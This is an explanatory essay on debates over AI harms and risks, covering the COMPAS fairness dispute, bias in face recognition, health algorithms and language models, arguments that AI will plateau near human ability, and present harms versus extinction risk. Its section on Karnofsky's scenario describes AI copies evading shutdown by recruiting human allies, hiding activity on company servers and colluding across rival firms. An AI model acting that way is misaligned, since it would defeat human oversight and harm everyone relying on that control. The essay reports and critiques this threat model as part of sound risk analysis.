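A third exchange that year shows how easily the two kinds of argument get mixed up. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts didn't expect superintelligence soon as evidence against Bostrom's claim that it could threaten humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't assume that superintelligence is imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now. They also noted that someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will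 probably work on fairness whatever they think of AI's future. A belief in fast or discontinuous progress, however, makes preparing for advanced AI look much more urgent.

### The COMPAS risk score

The fairness agenda got much of its evidence from COMPAS, software that Northpointe sold to American courts. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* described two people arrested in Florida for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black teenager, received a high score, while Vernon Prater, a white man with a conviction for armed robbery, received a low one. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

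Two cases prove little, so the journalists also analysed the scores in bulk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the records of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 whose scores came before trial, and matched these to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets, and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their main comparison covers 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

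| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. After the journalists adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later offences, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Age had a larger effect than race. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a higher score.

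That July, Northpointe published a reply by its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They argued that a fair comparison starts from the rating, because that is all a judge can see. About the same share of Black and white defendants with a higher-risk rating went on to reoffend, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. If anything, it slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. The score also ranked people by risk about equally well within each race. ProPublica had found this too, with an accuracy of 62.5% in ranking pairs of white defendants and 62.3% in ranking pairs of Black defendants.

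Both sides had their figures right. They disagreed about which figures measure fairness.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed that the conflict was mathematical. Chouldechova's version uses four quantities:

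- The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The predictive value, *v*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The miss rate, *m*, is the share of reoffenders who escape a flag.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a flag.

The first three determine the fourth. Out of a whole group, the correctly flagged share is *p*(1 − *m*). Each correct flag comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who don't reoffend gives

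false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a predictive value of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
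| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

An innocent person in the group with the higher base rate is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in the other group, although the two groups have equal results on the other two measures.

The same formula shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. If the score's overall predictive value of 61% and overall miss rate of 37% had applied to both races, the base rates in ProPublica's data would still have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That difference is roughly three-quarters of the gap ProPublica reported.

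Kleinberg and his colleagues proved a similar result for scores with many levels. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who don't. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but as long as prediction is imperfect and base rates differ, somebody has to choose which errors to equalise. If a court required a false positive rate of 7.5% for both groups in the example and kept the predictive value at 70%, the score would have to miss 82.5% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, against 30% in the other. Alternatively, the court could let the predictive value differ, so that a flagged defendant's chance of reoffending would depend on their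 group. Each choice shifts harm between defendants who would not have reoffended and the victims of those who would. Researchers can calculate the size of that harm, but the calculation doesn't settle who should bear it.

The base rates can also be disputed. They count arrests, so if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, people who live there will have higher recorded rates for the same behaviour. A score can then match the records perfectly and still be unfair. Crawford and Calo had asked for this kind of inquiry into how police data are produced.

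Later work corrected part of the COMPAS evidence but didn't settle the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had required two years of follow-up for people who didn't reoffend but not for those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. With the same cutoff for everyone, the overall reoffending rate fell from 45% to 36%. Predictive values also changed, but the false positive and miss rates central to ProPublica's story barely moved. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed short descriptions of the defendants to people recruited online. Their pooled guesses were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, and their errors followed a similar pattern by race. A formula using only age and the number of past convictions did about as well. These results make the case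 for a proprietary score rather weak under any definition of fairness.

### Faces and hospital patients

Some unfairness doesn't involve a trade-off of this sort. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets were no use for comparing skin types, since people with lighter skin made up 80% of one and 86% of another. The researchers therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale. These were the error rates in spring 2017:

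| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that published only its overall figure would have hidden most of this. Lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only South African members, whose photographs were consistent in quality. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women. The cause may be face shapes or hairstyles that can accompany darker skin and were rare in the training data, rather than skin colour itself.

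In this case, the companies helped one group without making another worse off. Raji and Buolamwini tested the same three firms again in 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study hadn't named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The comparison suggests that public criticism worked, though nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too.

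Identifying people is a more serious use of the technology than sorting faces by sex. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms for this purpose. Many wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. But accuracy doesn't settle whether police should use face recognition at all, because a system that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for surveillance.

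In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. They compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Selecting patients by health would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 18% to 47%.

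The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted the cost of each patient's care, as intended. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor. Cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of cost and health instead, the measured bias fell by 84%. The fix was technically simple once somebody noticed that cost was the wrong target, but noticing this required records of the patients' actual health, which few outsiders see.

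### Bias in language models

Language models raised the question of fairness again in a different form. They can do the work of a recruiter or a doctor's assistant without being trained to score people, so researchers now usually test them by changing only a name or a description.

The results for hiring are mixed. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta rate about 361,000 invented résumés. The models generally rated women higher than equally qualified men and Black men lower than white men. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models that seemed neutral in a simple test became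 biased when the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a limit on how many candidates to accept. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. A single average for "bias in language models" would therefore mean very little, and a firm can't assume that a model that passed a simple test will be fair in its recruitment software.

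Models that avoid openly prejudiced statements can still make prejudiced associations. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or standard American English without mentioning race. In hypothetical murder trials, the models chose the death penalty for 28% of defendants who spoke African American English and 23% of those who spoke standard American English. Training on human feedback had reduced open stereotypes but not hidden ones. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted psychological tests of implicit bias and found widespread stereotypes in eight models that did well on standard tests of explicit bias.

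Medical advice shows similar effects. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. These studies all tested models that developers have since replaced, so their exact figures may not apply to the latest ones. But Hofmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that the larger ones were no less prejudiced about dialect.

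## 2017 to 2024: Arguments that AI would level off near human ability

Ng thought superintelligence might be centuries away. Other sceptics doubted that AI would ever get far beyond people. They argued that intelligence depends on a body and a culture, that systems trained to imitate people can't surpass them, that human-made training data will run out, that each improvement takes more resources than the last, or that little improvement is possible beyond human ability. Most of these arguments don't support a plateau at the human level, because they give no reason for progress to stop there and not well below or far above it.

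### Body, culture and environment

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural network library Keras, argued against Good's argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that every intelligent system we know of is specialised for its own situation. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. He concluded that improving an AI's "brain" without changing its surroundings would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't by itself raise a factory's output.

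Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He thought civilisation, with its billions of brains and accumulated books and tools, solves the hard problems. No single person could build a human-level AI, and he saw no reason to think a single AI could build a better one.

This is an argument against an intelligence explosion more than for a plateau. Chollet expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually and to keep improving it at a roughly steady pace. He denied only that one mind could become far more capable than everything around it.

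The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a related objection. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, complained that people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. He thought intelligence had many dimensions and concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept; Leonhard (2017) reproduced the passage in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. But one system could still be ahead on every dimension, just as one decathlete can beat another in all ten events. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, called Kelly's case unconvincing and said that machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually.

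Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds with no patterns, where the past is no guide to the future. He argued that our world has patterns and that some methods can find more of them than others.

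Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67%. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. But it can't detect that a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, which a person would notice quickly. A person is a more general predictor than the rule, and he saw no reason why a machine couldn't be more general than a person.

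He also thought the observation about high IQs proved little. All people have nearly the same brain design, so the gap between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann covers only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that was no reason to conclude that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

Chalmers had already answered a similar argument, that intelligence needs a body and a culture, in 2012. He replied that, if so, developers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate both. Language models have since weakened the objection about culture, because they learn from a large part of what people have written.

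A more modest version of Chollet's point still holds. An AI that needs to know how the world works must sometimes run experiments and wait for the results. Yudkowsky accepted that some experience is necessary, but not that it must take decades. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with only computers to experiment on, progress might be 50 times faster. By that guess, waiting for experiments would cancel most of the gain in thinking speed, but the remaining 50-fold speedup would still be enormous.

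In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets, and proposed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure it. By this definition, a program that plays brilliant chess after a billion games may not be very intelligent. In *François Chollet*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he repeated that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment acting together. By June 2024, according to Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024), he thought that large language models would never be truly intelligent, although other approaches to AI might be. If he is right, developers could pass the limit by changing methods, so it does not support the idea of a lasting plateau at human level.

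### Can an imitator surpass its teachers?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in text that people have written. A perfect predictor would write as people do, including their mistakes. If it had to continue a chess game between two beginners, it would play like a beginner, because its training rewards it for predicting the players' moves, not for winning. On this view, more human text brings a model closer to human ability but can't take it beyond that level.

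The reply is that people make different mistakes, which can cancel out. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, so a system that learned to give the majority's answer would be more accurate than any one of the judges.

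The gain disappears if all three judges learned from the same textbook and get exactly the same questions wrong, because the majority is then right 60% of the time. Adding judges may not help even if their errors only partly overlap. Suppose each judge correctly answers 80% of ordinary questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 30% of the rest, which involve a popular misconception. Each judge still averages 60%.

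| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, popular misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 62.4% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

With 101 judges, the majority is almost always right about the ordinary questions and almost always wrong about the others, so it does no better than one judge. A model trained on the writing of millions of people has the same problem wherever most of them are mistaken.

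Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained small language models to predict the next character in a game's written record. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

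The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. This is a large gain for the model that had learned from players rated no higher than 1000, because a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% under the standard rating formula. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

In the experiment, the two successful models surpassed the players they learned from only when a setting called temperature was low. A model gives every possible move a probability, and temperature controls how strongly it favors the most probable ones. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it assigned, so it blunders about as often as the people it learned from. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move, which works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a perfect imitator at a temperature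 of 1 can't do better than the best of the players it imitates, because its results are an average of theirs.

Lowering the temperature helped most in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one bad mistake. If different players make that mistake in different places, the most common move in any one position is usually sound.

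The other condition was variety. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random slips. The stronger players' remaining weaknesses would then be ones they share. In support, the researchers found less variety in the moves of the group with the higher rating limit. They could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

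The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never surpass the people it learned from. But it also suggests a higher limit, reached when the teachers' errors no longer cancel out. The researchers said they had shown that imitation can remove errors, but not that it can produce new abstract reasoning. They also proved that a model can improve by combining what it learns from teachers who are good at different things. A model trained on medicine by doctors and on law by lawyers could cover far more than any one person knows, even if someone already knew each part of it. If imitation has a limit, then, it is closer to the best of what people know collectively than to the ability of any individual.

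### Games and answers that a machine can check

An AI can learn without imitating people. DeepMind's first AlphaGo started from records of human games, but a later version, AlphaGo Zero, used none. It began by playing against itself almost at random. For each move, it searched ahead through possible continuations, which gave it a better choice than its neural network's first guess. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round of searching better, and so on.

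Chollet had argued that a single mind can't do without its civilisation. Yudkowsky replied that humanity also taught itself, since nobody else was there to teach it. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It needed no human teacher or judge, because the rules of Go determine who wins. In three days it reached a level far above the best human players, surpassing everything that generations of players had learned from one another without access to any of it. Go is a very small world with fixed rules, though, and success there doesn't prove that the same approach works for science or politics.

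The same approach works for any problem whose answers a machine can check. A computer can run a program's tests, or compare a solution in mathematics with the known answer. A model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success to learn from. In this way a model can learn solutions that no person has shown it. But if its chance of success is zero, more attempts won't help.

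This method also needs a fast and reliable check. Testing a program may take seconds, while testing a drug takes years, and no test can show that a foreign policy was the best one available. The imitation argument is therefore strongest in fields where people have to judge the results. Even there, people can often recognise work that is better than their own. An editor can choose the better of two arguments without being able to write either, and a model trained on those choices may learn to write better than the editor.

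### Running out of human data

Even if imitation could take AI further, developers might run out of text to train on, because they keep using more of it and people produce only so much. Scaling laws are equations that relate a model's errors to its size, training data and training computation. Thorstad notes that in leading versions of these laws, a shortage of one input, such as data, can hold back a model even if the others keep growing.

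The laws also imply that much more data brings only a modest improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors more data can remove fall in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. Ten times as much text then removes about 21% of them, and removing half takes 1,024 times as much. A developer who had already used most of the world's good text couldn't get that much more.

One way around this is to use the data better. A person learns to speak and reason from far less text than a language model is trained on, so current methods must be wasting much of the information in that text. Another is to generate new data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. This works best where a machine can check the results. If a model trains on its own unchecked output, it also trains on its errors.

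Machine translation had already nearly run out of one kind of data, the parallel texts that Ng mentioned in 2015. It kept improving because researchers found better methods and learned to use text that had no translation. They may not be able to do the same when ordinary text runs short. But there is no reason the world's supply of text should be just enough to bring an AI to human level and no further. If data ran out, progress could stall well below that level in some fields and well above it in others.

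### When each gain costs more

Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make as research proceeds, just as the fish left in a pond are harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put in vastly more money and people while each unit of research effort became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad thinks AI research will face the same problem, even if AIs do the research.

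He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of those thousands of times more efficient overnight. There is also limited room to shrink transistors, which are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom.

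The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), had used a series of shrinking gains, much like Chalmers's example, in which intelligence never more than doubles. He added that progress could slow because the problems get harder, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called a "complexity brake".

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the same mathematical point against Chalmers. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step, so a critic has to show why the gains would shrink, not just that they might. He added that getting from human-level AI to something smarter takes only a limited improvement, which diminishing returns don't rule out. Thorstad hardly disputes this, since he accepts that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes slightly beyond current knowledge and argues instead against growth by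 many orders of magnitude.

Unlike a new drug, though, a better AI can add to the research effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists model this. Let *A* be the AI's capability and *k* a constant. Then

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, as in Thorstad's pond. The number λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at once. If λ is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, even though ideas are getting harder to find, and slower than exponential when β is greater.

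The value of *r* makes an enormous difference to the timing. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes one year:

| *r* | Time until capability has grown a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 74 years |
| 0 | 999 years |
| −1 | about 333,000 years |

The equation lets capability grow forever in all of these cases, but in the last two it grows so slowly that people would call it a plateau. Only severe diminishing returns could therefore produce something very like levelling off, and nothing in the equation puts the slowdown near human ability. In these models *A* usually measures how efficiently an AI uses its computers, so they describe a growing workforce better than a growing intellect, as Ord acknowledges.

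Ord thinks the fastest kind of growth is harder to achieve than such models imply. Capability can shoot towards infinity by a certain date only if the time taken by each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If designing and training a new system always takes at least a month, this can't happen, however large the gain from each round. He also expects any real growth to flatten out eventually, but it might do so only after capability has risen by many orders of magnitude, so this doesn't support the view that AI will level off near human ability.

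Thorstad's last piece of evidence is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. The gains look linear partly because of the scale used to measure them. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the stronger side's expected score, relative to its opponent's, by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Chess programs also improved steadily through the human range, beat the world champion in 1997 and kept improving. Thorstad is right that linear gains in a rating fall short of an explosion, but in chess they didn't lead to a plateau.

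### How much room there is above us

The last argument, which Chalmers considered in 2010, is that humans are already at the limit of possible intelligence. He also considered a variant in which humans are at a local peak, so that smarter minds are possible but no small change to a mind like ours would lead to one. Unlike the other arguments, either of these would be a direct reason to expect AI to level off near human ability.

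Chalmers saw no sign that human thought is near the limits physics allows. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb, and an AI in a data centre has neither constraint. Yudkowsky added evidence from human ancestors, whose brains grew steadily over the last few million years. Because bigger brains also have disadvantages, he inferred that extra brainpower was becoming more valuable then. That doesn't show that the trend would continue beyond humans, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the highest intelligence possible.

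A local peak is harder to rule out for a copy of a human brain than for other kinds of AI. Developers who change a neural network's size or training method are not making small changes to a human mind, so a peak in human biology needn't apply to the networks they build.

The argument is more convincing for particular tasks. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't play it better. Some useful tasks may have similar ceilings, because the necessary information doesn't exist or because the outcome depends on chance. Critics of superintelligence later proposed forecasting and persuasion as examples. If enough important tasks are like this, AI's practical advantage over people could stay small even if its general ability kept rising. But the best human chess players also once seemed close to the ceiling, and programs now play much better than they do.

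### Why a plateau might still be dangerous

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could overpower humanity even if one of these arguments is right and it stops at human level. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he estimated that whoever built the first human-level system could use the computers that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

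The estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes much more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and that training it would take 10³⁰ computing operations. Running one copy at human speed would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or a little over 300 million years. The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equivalent to some 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

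These figures are very uncertain. If running a copy took a hundred times as much computation, because the system reasoned at length before each action, there would be about three million copies. The company would also need money to keep its computers running after paying for training. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a smaller number of copies but assumes that they work faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Each million copies would then do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although they might often have to wait for events in the physical world.

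Karnofsky set aside the question of why AIs would turn against people. He assumed that they would, and that they would cooperate with one another, then asked whether they could win. People could try to switch off the computers, but Karnofsky thought the AIs might prevent this by recruiting human allies, hiding what they were doing on company servers, or waiting until the economy depended on them. He also thought competition between companies and governments wouldn't help if the AIs on every side were working together.

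The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. Copies of one system may share its aims, but systems from rival companies may not, and people could use some of them to watch the others. Having many copies would also help less than one would expect from their number, because they would share blind spots, like the judges with the same misconception, and often give the same wrong answer. In a game that Yudkowsky cites for another purpose, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people coordinating their moves online. Yudkowsky blamed the crowd's loss on the slowness of human speech, however, and AI systems could exchange information much faster.

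If AI levelled off near human ability, capable people could still understand the plans of any single copy of an AI, which would make defence easier. But it would be difficult to check the work of millions of copies at once. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky called this danger an AI "population explosion". He recommended research on giving AI systems the right aims, monitoring for dangerous abilities, support for careful AI companies, and better security to stop people from stealing the models.

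## 2020 to 2026: Present harms against extinction risk

Karnofsky wanted researchers to prepare for AI systems that nobody had yet built. Some people who had found bias in working systems thought this was the wrong priority, and that talk of AI wiping out humanity was making matters worse. The two sides argued in papers and open letters, most of them published after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

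### From stochastic parrots to the extinction statement

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned against building ever larger language models. They compared such a model to a parrot because it strings words together from patterns in its training text without understanding what the words mean. Training it uses a lot of energy, and the people climate change hits hardest often speak languages that the largest models serve badly. Developers also scrape far more text from the web than anyone can check, so the models learn the prejudices of the people who write most online. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's research on AI ethics when they wrote the paper. Google managers objected to it, and neither woman still worked there when it was published.

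"Stochastic parrot" has since become shorthand for the belief that language models can't become very capable. The complaints about energy and data don't require that belief, because a more capable model trained in the same way would have the same faults.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces its questions, including whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter cited the parrots paper in support, which annoyed the people who wrote it. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign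 citing their research*.

The four researchers published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with the letter that synthetic media should carry watermarks and that unelected technology executives shouldn't make decisions about AI alone. But they accused it of addressing none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few firms. This was a little unfair, since the letter also raised the question of whether people should automate away all the jobs, though only as a question about the future. The researchers wanted companies to disclose how they build and train their models and to answer for what the models produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as workers traumatised by filtering the models'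 output and artists whose work companies had used without paying.

That May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later developed a theory of AI as a normal technology.

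In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) to a group of overlapping ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. One of these is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list the conditions under which it has to work.

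The history may help explain why people find AGI attractive or frightening, but a belief with disreputable origins can still be true. The argument about testing doesn't have this weakness, but it also gives people who fear extinction another reason to fear AGI, so it offers little reason to put present harms ahead of existential risk.

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025). They accepted that long-term risks are serious but objected to treating superintelligence as inevitable, which leaves voters and governments to discuss only how to prepare for it. They also objected to longtermist calculations, which they thought would override concern for people living now, regardless of the evidence about present harms.

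### What each reason assumes

These writers give several reasons for putting present harms first, and only some of them depend on how AI progresses.

| Reason | Does it need a gradual takeoff or a plateau? |
|---|---|
| Present harms are certain | No, but it can't justify priority if work on extinction risk would save many more lives |
| The victims have a claim in justice | No |
| Researchers can measure and correct the harms | No, but leaving later dangers until researchers can measure them needs a gradual takeoff |
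| Talk of extinction diverts attention | No |
| Talk of extinction serves large firms | No |
| Better institutions also reduce later risk | Yes, a takeoff gradual enough for reforms to work first |
| Dangerous AI is far off, or will give plenty of warning | Yes, a gradual takeoff for the warning; "far off" is a separate forecast of dates |

A plateau at human level wouldn't rule out a takeover by the millions of AI copies that Karnofsky described. A critic who cites a plateau as an argument against extinction risk would have to argue that AI will level off well below human ability, or give some other reason to think the copies harmless.

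### Certain harms and small chances

Courts have used unfair risk scores and people have lost money to AI-generated scams, whereas human extinction through AI has not happened. Some critics think this difference alone is enough reason to put present harms first.

The usual reply is to multiply how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. The world has about 8 billion people, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means about 8 million expected deaths. Longtermists also count the people who would never be born, which makes the figure vastly larger.

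Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, compared prioritizing even a small risk of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a loss is infinite, multiplying it by any chance above zero still gives infinity, which outweighs every other concern. They pointed out that people don't set priorities this way. Asteroids could also destroy humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on deflecting them.

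The objection works against infinite losses, and perhaps against ones that count trillions of future people, but not against the 8 million, a finite number of people alive now. The comparison with asteroids is also imperfect, because astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, which is very rarely. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and that should make people doubt confident low estimates as well as high ones.

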